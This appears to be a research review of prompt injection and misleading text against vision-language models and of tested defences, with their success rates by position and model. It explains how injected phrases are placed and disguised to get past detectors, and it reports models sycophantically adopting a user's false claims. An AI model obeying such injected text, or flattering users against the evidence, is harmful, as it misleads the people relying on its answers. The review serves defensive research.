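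When the correct answer was no, a false statement that the object was present raised the margin by 0.59, but a true statement that it was absent raised it by 0.61. Perhaps naming the object makes "Yes" more likely whether the sentence says it is present or absent. LLaVA-1.5 dates from 2023, and newer models may handle negation better, but that would need testing.

A neutral phrase should therefore match the injection phrase in length, position, introduction and answer format. Length may matter least, since short, medium and long sentences placed before the question all changed between 3.7% and 4.2% of LLaVA's answers.

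### Seeing without acting on it

A model whose answer contradicts a picture may have failed to detect the relevant detail, or may have detected it but not used it. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues, 2026) studied this with pictures of objects in unusual colours, such as a blue banana. The ten open models tested favoured the visible colour over the usual one in 58% to 96% of the pictures.

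The researchers trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to identify the visible colour from a model's internal vectors. The probes did this about equally well whether the model then answered with that colour or with the usual one. So in most models, missing visual information does not explain the errors.

In a test of what causes the answer, copying internal vectors from a run with a normal picture into a run with the altered one changed the answer to the usual colour in 60% to 84% of cases. Nearly all of the effect came from the vectors at the image's positions. This shows that the models use those vectors, but it doesn't show why a model given a blue banana says yellow, because copying the vectors in is much like showing the model a yellow banana instead. Adjusting the vectors to make models follow the picture more often improved accuracy by at most 3.8%.

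Here the picture conflicted with general knowledge rather than with a phrase in the prompt. *When Words Speak Louder Than Images* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing such a phrase by asking five models to fill a gap in a picture's caption. In cases where a model had correctly answered every question about the relevant visual details, accuracy was 1.8 to 7.8 percentage points lower when the caption's wording strongly suggested a wrong word than when it didn't. Accuracy was still about 90% or higher for every model, so in this task, models that recognized the details usually chose the right word too.

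In *Seeing Is Not Enough*, Dai, Huang and colleagues (2026) found a larger gap without any misleading text. They asked models for the colour of "the car" in pictures with several cars, where a good reply would list them or ask which one the user meant. Even when the prompt told the models to list the candidates first, GPT-5.4-mini settled on one answer 55% of the time, Mistral Small 3.2 85%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro only 10%.

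### Split beliefs or uncertainty

Hong and Quan's *To See or To Please* (2026) uses the term "split beliefs" for a model that registers something internally but answers as if it hadn't. They replaced each picture with a black one and asked nine open models the original question. In 28.1% of 9,000 cases, the models showed what they call visual sycophancy: the black image made statements such as "the image is black" more likely and changed the probabilities of the answer, but the model still made up an answer. In 47.8% of cases, the model refused or pointed out that the image was blank.

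Earlier versions of the paper reported a visual sycophancy rate of 75.9% because their test counted many explicit refusals as made-up answers. The corrected results vary greatly between models. Pixtral-12B showed the behaviour in 72% of cases, and the two Qwen3-VL models showed it in 1% and 4%.

Probes distinguished the black image from the real one with at least 99% accuracy in every model. Hong and Quan say this shows only that the model registers the missing picture, not that a model facing a real picture has encoded the correct answer and suppressed it. The experiment also included no false text or user pressure, so it can't show why an injection phrase would override the image.

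Eldagla, ElShafei and Anter (2026) argued in *Uncertainty, Not Concealment* against the stronger claim that VLMs detect a conflict between text and image and hide it. They showed four older open models chest X-rays with mismatched reports and asked whether the image supported the report, contradicted it or was inconclusive. None of the models ever answered that the image contradicted the report.

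The researchers looked for hidden knowledge in three ways. Linear probes only weakly separated matching from mismatched pairs, scoring 0.64 to 0.65 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They also pushed InternVL2-8B's internal vectors in the direction that the mismatched pairs had in common. The model still never reported a contradiction, though "inconclusive" answers rose from 8.5% to 16.9%. When they removed the "inconclusive" option, the model reported a contradiction for 3% of one kind of mismatched pair and none of the other two, compared with 1.3% of matching pairs.

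These results are good evidence against a concealed answer in that model and weaker evidence for uncertainty. An uncertain model could have chosen "inconclusive", but InternVL2-8B and Qwen2-VL mostly answered that the image supported the report. Eldagla and colleagues also didn't check whether the models could read the X-rays without a report. If the models couldn't, they had no conflict to detect and may have accepted the report by default.

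The two papers don't contradict each other. A model could reliably tell a black rectangle from a photograph but hardly ever notice that a report describes a different chest from the one shown, which is a harder task.

If text wins because the model is uncertain about the image, a fixed phrase should win mainly on pictures the model reads poorly. The results with misleading notes beside chest X-rays fit this explanation. It fits less well with the finding that GPT-4o followed a repeated false statement on almost three-quarters of the questions it had answered correctly. That result could also occur if the model reads the image correctly but doesn't use what it sees in its answer, but this explanation doesn't predict which phrases will win.

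### Obeying an instruction and believing an assertion

An order and a false claim about the picture can produce the same wrong answer. A model follows the order if it gives the demanded answer but would still use the picture for any question the order doesn't cover. It treats the claim as true if the claim also changes its answers to other questions that depend on the same fact.

Research on text-only models makes a similar distinction. *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) describes two benchmarks that separate a model's outward agreement from what it otherwise treats as true. One of them, PARROT, presents a false claim from a supposed expert and records whether the model's answer changes and how much its confidence in the true and false answers shifts. The log-odds formula alone can't make this distinction, because it gives the same result for an order and an assertion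 that raise the odds equally.

*Talked Out of the Truth* (Islam, Okuyama and colleagues, 2026) examined the written reasoning of five recent VLMs on questions they had previously answered correctly, with a user's wrong answer added to the prompt. A bare statement of the wrong answer led the models to adopt it 58% of the time on average, compared with 24% for an expression of strong conviction. The rate for bare statements ranged from 31% for Gemini 3 Flash to 79% for GPT-5.4-mini. Perhaps a bare statement reads as part of the question's facts, while "I'm convinced" marks the claim as an opinion.

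The models' reasoning failed under pressure about as often as their answers did. For Gemini 3 Flash, the averages across all kinds of pressure were 18% for reasoning and 17% for answers. This suggests that the models were not merely obeying, since their reasoning might then have described the picture correctly before they gave the wrong answer. When Islam and colleagues gave the models back their own reasoning from runs without pressure, 79% of the wrong answers on a set of visual maths problems became correct.

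They conclude that the corrupted reasoning causes the wrong answer. The experiment does show that the answer follows the reasoning in the prompt. But a model given a complete argument for the right answer only has to finish it, so the result doesn't show what made the original reasoning go wrong. A model can also reach its conclusion before it writes out its reasoning, as may have happened with the surgical videos.

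Lai and Huang similarly note that, in their own measurements, a model that sides with the text may still have noticed the conflict. On strange pictures, GPT-5.1's answers agreed with the false text in 92.0% of cases when text and picture arrived together, but in only 8.4% when a procedure made the model examine the picture first. The false text's influence therefore depended on its being present while the model read the picture, but these figures don't show whether the model had believed it.

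Follow-up questions would be a more direct test. If a phrase describes a green traffic light as red, a researcher could ask in one conversation what colour the light is and in another whether the cars may go. A model that has accepted the claim should get both wrong, while one that follows an order to answer "red" should get only the colour wrong. The prompt should contain an order in some trials and an assertion in others, and the two should name the same answer and be the same length.

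### Which explanation could account for a position effect

Only the experiment with unrelated sentences measured a position effect directly. It suggests that some of a late phrase's advantage may be unrelated to its meaning. A sentence after the question also separates the question from the answer, which could do harm in the same way as an image placed there.

Barua and colleagues always put the image first, then the passage, then the question, so their weights are not evidence about other orders. Their formula could still account for position in two ways. A late phrase might supply more evidence by itself, or the model might give the same evidence more weight when it comes late and competes with a picture.

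To tell these possibilities apart, an experiment could put the image first, place a false claim and a matched neutral sentence at the beginning, middle and end of the text, and measure the log-odds of the false answer. It would test each prompt with both the real picture and a plain grey image.

| Result | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| The neutral sentence and the false claim gain equally at the end | Late text shifts the answer whatever it says |
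| Only the false claim gains at the end, with both the real and the grey image | A late claim supplies more evidence by itself |
| Only the false claim gains at the end, and only with the real picture | Position changes how the model weighs the claim against the picture |

More than one of these could be true, and the size of each gain would show how much it contributes.

If the model has a causal mask, a failure to encode the image can't explain a position effect in this experiment, because the image comes before the text.

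When the image comes last, the phrase could also impair how the model encodes it. A researcher could test this by training a probe to read the correct answer from the vectors at the image's positions, then checking whether the probe does worse when the phrase comes before the image. If the probe fails, the phrase may have changed what the model took from the image, but if it still succeeds while the model gives the false answer, the phrase has changed how the model uses that information.

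## Defences that have been tested

A defence against injection phrases can act on the prompt, on the input before it reaches the model, or on the model itself. Evaluating a defence requires measuring both how many attacks still succeed and how well the model still does its ordinary work, since a filter that rejects every prompt stops all attacks but is useless. It also matters whether the attacker was adaptive, meaning that they knew about the defence and kept revising the phrase to get past it. People who copy a universal phrase from a website aren't adaptive, though someone writing a new one may be.

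### Instructions to the model

The simplest defence is to add an instruction to the prompt. In an experiment with cancer images, Clusmann and colleagues tried an instruction to behave ethically, a second instance of the model that checked the first one's answer, and both together. The ethical instruction lowered the share of attacks in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet reported no lesion from 64.8% (35 of 54) to 27.8% (15 of 54). That model missed 17% of lesions even without an attack, so the injection may not have caused many of the remaining misses. None of the three strategies worked on Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4o or Reka Core.

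The second instance had to search the image for malicious content and then either repeat the first answer or give its own. But it received the same image, so an instruction written there could mislead it too.

Since every picture showed a cancer, the ethical instruction might have helped simply by making Claude 3.5 Sonnet report disease more readily. Only a test that included healthy patients could rule this out.

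Lee and colleagues compared three system prompts on GPT-5.5, using the 73 chest X-rays that it had classified correctly from the image alone. One was their usual prompt. Another named the X-ray as the primary evidence, and the last told the model to prefer the X-ray if the other information disagreed with it. GPT-5.5 switched to a wrong answer at these rates:

| System prompt | Misleading earlier report | Misleading preliminary note |
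|---|---|---|
| Usual prompt | 54.8% | 76.7% |
| X-ray is the primary evidence | 57.5% | 75.3% |
| Prefer the X-ray in a conflict | 37.0% | 41.1% |

The last prompt cut switches after a misleading note from 56 to 30. Chance is unlikely to explain this drop, since only eight answers differed between two runs with the usual prompt and the same notes.

The pilot did not include accurate reports or notes, so the cost of this prompt is unknown. It could be high. In the main experiment, GPT-5.5 classified 30.4% of all X-rays correctly from the image alone, 70.8% with an accurate note and 10.8% with a misleading one. If a share q of the notes is misleading, a model that keeps using them has an expected accuracy of

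70.8% × (1 − q) + 10.8% × q

This falls below 30.4% only when q is above about 67%, so a prompt that made GPT-5.5 ignore all notes would do more harm than good unless more than about two-thirds of them were false. The threshold would be lower with ordinary notes, because a radiologist based this benchmark's accurate notes on the final report, which made them unusually informative.

In other experiments, protective instructions did little or backfired. Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Moground*, told seven small open models that a caption might be irrelevant and that they should judge from the image. The captions misled the models slightly more often than without this warning. Jung and Wang (2026), in *The Cost of Context*, gave models retrieved documents along with an image and an instruction to prioritise visual evidence. On three models, the instruction changed the share of correct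 answers that became wrong when the documents were added by less than one percentage point. Hong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Erase the Injected Region*, tested two protective prompts against instructions inserted into videos. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model followed the inserted instructions 19% of the time with neither prompt, 33% with one and 39% with the other.

GPT-5.5 may have done better because it is a much more capable model. But the wording must matter too, since the prompt that only named the X-ray as primary evidence failed on GPT-5.5. The successful prompt told the model what to do when the sources disagreed.

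### Filters that look for the phrase

A filter can reject a suspicious input or cut out the suspicious part. *Can Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks Be Detected and Removed?* reports tests of both on text-only documents. The researchers built two sets of 900 questions, each with a document that contained the answer. They inserted instructions meant for phishing, advertising or propaganda at the beginning, middle or end of the documents.

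Existing detectors were weakest at different positions. Some injections opened with a fake reply, which made the user's task look finished. In one of the two sets, Meta's Prompt-Guard caught 40% of these at the beginning of a document, 86% in the middle and 71% at the end. A detector from the company Protect AI did best at the beginning, where it caught 64% of injections that combined several tricks, compared with 29% in the middle and 28% at the end.

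The researchers also trained their own detectors. Those trained on injections only at the beginning or only at the end of a document did well at that position but much worse elsewhere. Detectors trained on injections in the middle did better at other positions, probably because the middle covers many different places in a document. A small model called DeBERTa, trained on all three positions, caught at least 92% of the injections at each position.

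This detector also flagged 12% of clean documents from a source it had not seen in training. If one document in 1,000 contained an injection, it would raise about 124 false alarms for every attack. Rejecting every flagged document would therefore discard many clean ones, but removing only the suspicious sentences left Llama 3's accuracy on ordinary questions at 78%.

The researchers then compared complete defences. They added a warning after the user's instruction, repeated that instruction after the document, or used StruQ, a method that trains the model to ignore instructions in documents. They also tested two filters. Both used the DeBERTa detector to flag documents, after which one filter removed suspicious sentences and the other used a second model to find and delete the injected instruction. For injections that opened with a fake reply, the attack success rates on Llama 3 8B were:

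| Defence | Beginning | Middle | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.3% | 35.2% | 75.8% |
| Warning | 6.0% | 24.0% | 64.9% |
| Repeated instruction | 11.8% | 7.2% | 12.1% |
| StruQ | 0.8% | 17.7% | 75.3% |
| Remove suspicious sentences | 7.4% | 0.1% | 14.4% |
| Find and delete the instruction | 12.7% | 19.2% | 1.8% |

Which defence looks best depends on where the phrase is placed. StruQ would look almost perfect if the phrase were tested only at the beginning, but would appear to do nothing if it were tested only at the end. Wording also matters. StruQ had not been trained on fake replies, but against a plain instruction at the end it cut the success rate from 46.9% to 0.7%.

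Repeating the user's instruction after the document probably works partly by changing the phrase's position. The document originally came last, so a phrase at its end was the last text before the model's answer. With the defence, the repeated instruction comes last instead. It protected some models less than others, and the same attack at the end still succeeded 54% of the time on Qwen2-7B, down from 96%. Echoing the question after an image uses the same idea, but Abhinandan and colleagues tested it only for accuracy without attacks.

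A filter that searches for the exact wording of a known universal phrase will find it anywhere in a text, but an attacker can get past the filter by changing a word. A trained detector can recognise new wordings, but if its training examples all had the phrase at the end, moving the phrase to the beginning may be enough to hide it. Developers therefore need to vary both position and wording in training and testing. Attackers can also disguise a phrase without altering it. For example, repeating the template helped GhostPrompt's phrases get past a perplexity filter.

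A false claim about a picture is harder for a filter to detect than the instructions in this benchmark. A sentence stating that a surgical video shows no sponge looks like an ordinary clinical note and contains no instruction. To recognise it as false, a filter would have to examine the video, and it could make the same mistakes as the model it protects.

Text inside an image is also harder to filter, because a program must read the letters before a text filter can search them. If that program is worse than the VLM at reading faint text, the filter can miss a phrase that the VLM reads. Gemini 3.1 Pro would be especially vulnerable, since it followed injected text that had almost no contrast with the page.

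### Training a model to ignore the injected region

Hong and colleagues train the model to answer as it would if the part of the image, recording or video containing the phrase were blank. This removes the need to find the phrase when the model is in use.

In training, the researchers know where the phrase is because they put it there. They make a second version of the input with a white patch, silence or black frames in its place. A frozen copy of the original model, the teacher, receives this blanked version, while the model in training, the student, receives the attacked one. The student writes an answer, and at each token the method compares its next-token probabilities with the teacher's:

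loss = average over answer tokens of KL(teacher ‖ student)

KL divergence measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's, and it is zero when they match. Lowering the loss therefore teaches the student to answer as if the phrase were absent. After training, the defence does not need to find or remove the phrase.

The team tested two sizes of Qwen2.5-Omni, a model that accepts images, audio and video. They compared their method with several others, including ARGUS, an earlier defence that adjusts the model's internal vectors and filters its replies. For the 3-billion-parameter model, accuracy on the user's questions was:

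| Input | Clean, no defence | Attacked, no defence | Attacked, ARGUS | Attacked, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 51.7% | 42.6% | 49.8% | 54.1% |
| Audio | 60.6% | 25.9% | 33.1% | 60.1% |
| Video | 38.0% | 20.2% | 36.8% | 39.4% |

With the new method, neither the smaller nor the larger model followed any of the injected instructions. The results also show that an attack can fail as a targeted injection but still cause disruption, so counting followed instructions isn't enough. Without a defence, the smaller model followed only 4.8% of the instructions in images, but its accuracy still fell by nine points. On audio, ARGUS reduced the share of followed instructions from 18.4% to 0.1%, yet the model still answered only a third of the user's questions correctly.

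Hong and colleagues measured this remaining influence by comparing each model's next-token probabilities when the injected speech was present and when it was blanked out. The KL divergence, averaged over both directions, was 6.26 without a defence, 5.15 with ARGUS and 0.0095 with their method.

The new method has a smaller advantage over the best alternative, SecOPD, a similar training method designed for text attacks. SecOPD also stopped all the injected instructions. Its accuracy on attacked inputs was within three points of the new method's in all three rows of the table, and was slightly higher on audio with the larger model.

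Training did little harm to normal use. On six other benchmarks, the smaller model averaged 58.5% before training and between 57.8% and 58.2% after it, depending on the kind of input used in training. The most obvious concern is reading, since the method teaches a model to disregard some text in images. After training on images, the score on a test of reading text in pictures fell from 81.9% to 79.1%. ARGUS disrupted normal use far more. Its filter refused 83% of ordinary maths problems in the version for images and 96% in the version for audio.

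The image attacks were easy to separate from the picture because each was a block of black text on white, pasted along one side. The text contained requests for random strings and no false claims about what the picture showed. The training could in principle also work for false captions, since the teacher would answer from the rest of the picture. It would be harder to apply to a false number in a scanned laboratory report, where blanking the number would also remove information the user needs.

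Hong and colleagues did not test adaptive attacks. An attacker who could query the trained model might find wording or a layout that the training had not covered.

### Reducing the influence of text in general

Other methods aim to make models rely more on the image, whether or not anyone has attacked the prompt. Zhou and colleagues built questions that a model can answer from the image but not from its caption. They counted a model as distracted when it answered correctly from the image alone but wrongly once it also had the caption.

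They then fine-tuned each model on such questions. In some training examples they removed the caption, and in others they replaced it with one that pointed to a wrong answer. Other examples had the answer in the text, so that the models would not learn to ignore text altogether. The resulting change to the weights, Δ, can be added at any strength w:

new weights = original weights + w × Δ

The researchers chose a strength of 0.5. Higher values cost more in general ability, and at 1.5 the worst-affected model lost 10.3 percentage points on standard tests. Averaged over seven models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, the results at 0.5 were:

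| Method | Distraction, main test set | Distraction, tempting captions | Distraction, retrieved captions | Change in general accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.6% | 27.4% | 2.6% | – |
| Instruction to judge from the image | 8.3% | 29.9% | 2.9% | +0.3 points |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 12.0% | 31.8% | 4.7% | −1.5 points |
| Contrastive decoding | 5.3% | 22.9% | 2.6% | +0.3 points |
| Weight change | 3.7% | 13.6% | 1.9% | −0.1 points |

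Contrastive decoding runs the model with and without the image and favours answers that the image makes more likely. It helped on two of the three sets. Only the weight change helped on all three, and it reduced distraction by 29% to 51% on average. No model lost more than 1.2 points of general accuracy.

The tempting captions are the closest of these to an attack. A person wrote them to include words from the wrong options, but they did not answer the question or give instructions. The training examples included captions that contradicted the picture, so the method might also help against false statements, but Zhou and colleagues did not test that.

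The models were most easily distracted on questions where the correct answer had only a narrow lead over the alternatives, which is consistent with the finding that unrelated text mainly changes uncertain answers. It also suggests that better vision could be a defence. Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 read the pictures better on average than the open models, and the tempting captions distracted them on only 9.1% and 11.7% of the questions they could answer.

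Jung and Wang's method corrects attention while the model processes the prompt, without changing the model's weights. It first runs the model with only the image and the question, and records how much attention the answer position gives to the image and how concentrated that attention is. When the retrieved documents are added, the method pushes both values back towards the recorded ones.

It also lowers the attention to text at the beginning or end if those parts draw more than the average for the text. For a token in the second half, the reduction in its raw attention score is

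penalty = λ × (2r − 1)²

Here r is the token's relative position, from 0.5 at the midpoint to 1 at the end, and λ is how far the average score of the last fifth exceeds the average for the whole text. The score of a token 95% of the way through falls by 0.81λ, while that of a token 60% of the way through falls by 0.04λ. A mirror-image formula applies to the first half.

This makes it the only method here that explicitly corrects for position. However, a phrase in the exact middle gets no penalty, so an attacker who knew about the method could put the phrase there. The text also includes the user's question, which the penalty may weaken if it comes last.

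For MedGemma-4B on chest X-rays, the method reduced the share of correct answers that retrieved reports turned wrong from 13.6% to 8.4%. Because the model relied less on text, the share of wrong answers that the reports corrected also fell, from 28.0% to 24.3%. Overall accuracy rose from 66.3% to 68.3%. For another model on satellite images, the share of correct answers lost fell only from 24.8% to 23.6%.

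The chest X-ray test included no attack documents, and it may overstate how well the position penalty works. Jung and Wang always put the correct report in the middle, with less relevant reports around it, so lowering attention to the beginning and end favoured that report.

The researchers attribute the lost answers partly to reduced attention to the image, but they found that attention fell by about the same amount whether the model answered correctly or not. The drop alone therefore can't explain why some answers fail, and restoring attention may not stop a convincing false statement from misleading the model.

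Averaging over two image placements and decoding from both image orders could also strengthen the image's influence. Their developers did not test either method against false text.

### Combining defences

If each defence misses some attacks, using several together seems sensible. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DEFENSE COMPOSER*, tested this with 13 defences for text-based agents, in 65 combinations of one to four. The agents used Gemini 2.5 Flash to complete tasks in banking, travel, office work and messaging. These were the results for an undefended agent and two of the combinations:

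| Defences | User tasks completed without an attack | Success of fixed attacks | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.0% | 13.3% | – |
| Two: mark where outside text begins and ends, limit the available tools | 77.5% | 0.4% | 8.0% |
| Four: mark outside text, clean it in two ways, check each action | 5.0% | 0.0% | 8.0% |

With the set of four defences, the agent completed only two of 40 ordinary tasks. Its perfect result on attack success is therefore misleading, because it could hardly do anything, including carry out an attacker's instructions. The extra defences also gave no benefit against adaptive attacks.

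The researchers traced 30 of the 38 failed tasks to interactions between the defences. For example, one defence might remove a detail that the next needed to approve an action, or add markers that damaged a file name. Repairing these interactions raised the completion rate from 5% to 35% without letting any fixed attack through, but this was still less than half the undefended agent's rate.

A VLM with several filters could have the same problem. If one filter covers suspicious text in a scan, it may also cover the scan's labels, and a second filter that checks answers against those labels may then reject correct answers. Nobody has reported a comparable test of combined defences with images.

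### Which positions the tests covered

The full comparison of beginning, middle and end exists only for text documents. Tests with images mostly used one position or combined the results from several:

| Defence | Image in the prompt? | Where the phrase or misleading text stood |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical instruction, second model instance | Yes | Typed prompt, target picture or previous picture, with results combined |
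| Instruction to prefer the X-ray in a conflict | Yes | Between the image and the answer options |
| Filters and retraining against GhostPrompt | Yes | End of the text |
| Training to ignore the injected region | Yes | Beside the picture, or at varying times in audio and video, with results combined |
| Warnings, repeated instruction, StruQ, removal filters | No | Beginning, middle and end of a document, with separate results |
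| Training to ignore cues that name an answer | No | Four places around the question and options, with separate results |

The last row refers to Gupta and colleagues' experiment, in which resistance learned from cues before the question mostly faded when the cue came after the answer options. This result, along with those for StruQ and the detectors, is good reason to distrust a defence that has passed a test at only one position. Training a model to ignore an injected region may be less vulnerable to this problem for audio and video, because the training examples had injections at varying times, but confirming this would require separate results for early, middle and late injections.

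### What developers report about their own models

AI companies also test their models against injections, mostly in agents that browse the web, use software or read files. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 presents the model as an upgrade to Opus 4.8. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection*, no attack succeeded in Anthropic's 129 browser scenarios. In a separate test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers succeeded in 2.0% of cases within 15 attempts, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8.

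Zero successes in 129 scenarios is a strong result, but if the scenarios were a random sample of possible attacks, the true success rate could still be as high as about 2%. Real attackers also choose whichever attack works best, so their success rate could be higher.

The number of injection attempts can matter more than the success rate of any one attempt. VentureBeat reported Anthropic's February 2026 results for Opus 4.6 operating software through a graphical interface. A single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without extra safeguards. Within 200 attempts, the rate reached 78.6% without the safeguards and 57.1% with them. In a restricted coding environment, the model resisted all 200 attempts.

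If the attempts had been independent, eight would have been enough to reach about 79%. It took 200, which suggests that some scenarios were easy to attack and others resisted nearly every attempt. An average over scenarios is therefore a poor guide to the risk in any one application.

TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports a similar gap between kinds of attack. In results updated in August 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol failed against about 0.05% of direct attacks from GPT-Red, an automated attacker that OpenAI trained through self-play. When the instructions were hidden in material an agent processed, such as emails, web pages or uploaded files, 3.77% of attacks succeeded, compared with 3.32% and 2.94% for two other versions of GPT-5.6.

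Google DeepMind (2025) found that simple defences, including filters and markers around outside text, showed promise against non-adaptive attacks. SecurityWeek reported a harder test, in which an automated attacker repeatedly rewrote an injection in an email and kept the versions that worked best. It succeeded 99.8% of the time against Gemini 2.0 and 53.6% of the time against Gemini 2.5, which Google had trained to resist such attacks.

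That test was clearly adaptive. Repeated attempts alone do not make a test adaptive, because an attacker could work through a list of phrases written in advance. Anthropic has also tested models against adaptive attackers and run a live bug bounty, in which outsiders look for attacks that work.

None of these figures isolates phrases written in images. Some of the attacks on Opus 4.6 probably reached it as pictures of text, because an agent that uses a graphical interface usually works from screenshots. The Repeat-After-Me experiment did use images, and phrases rewritten for each document worked far more often than a fixed phrase on Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 are newer and may resist phrases in images better, but a low success rate for typed injections would not be enough to show that.
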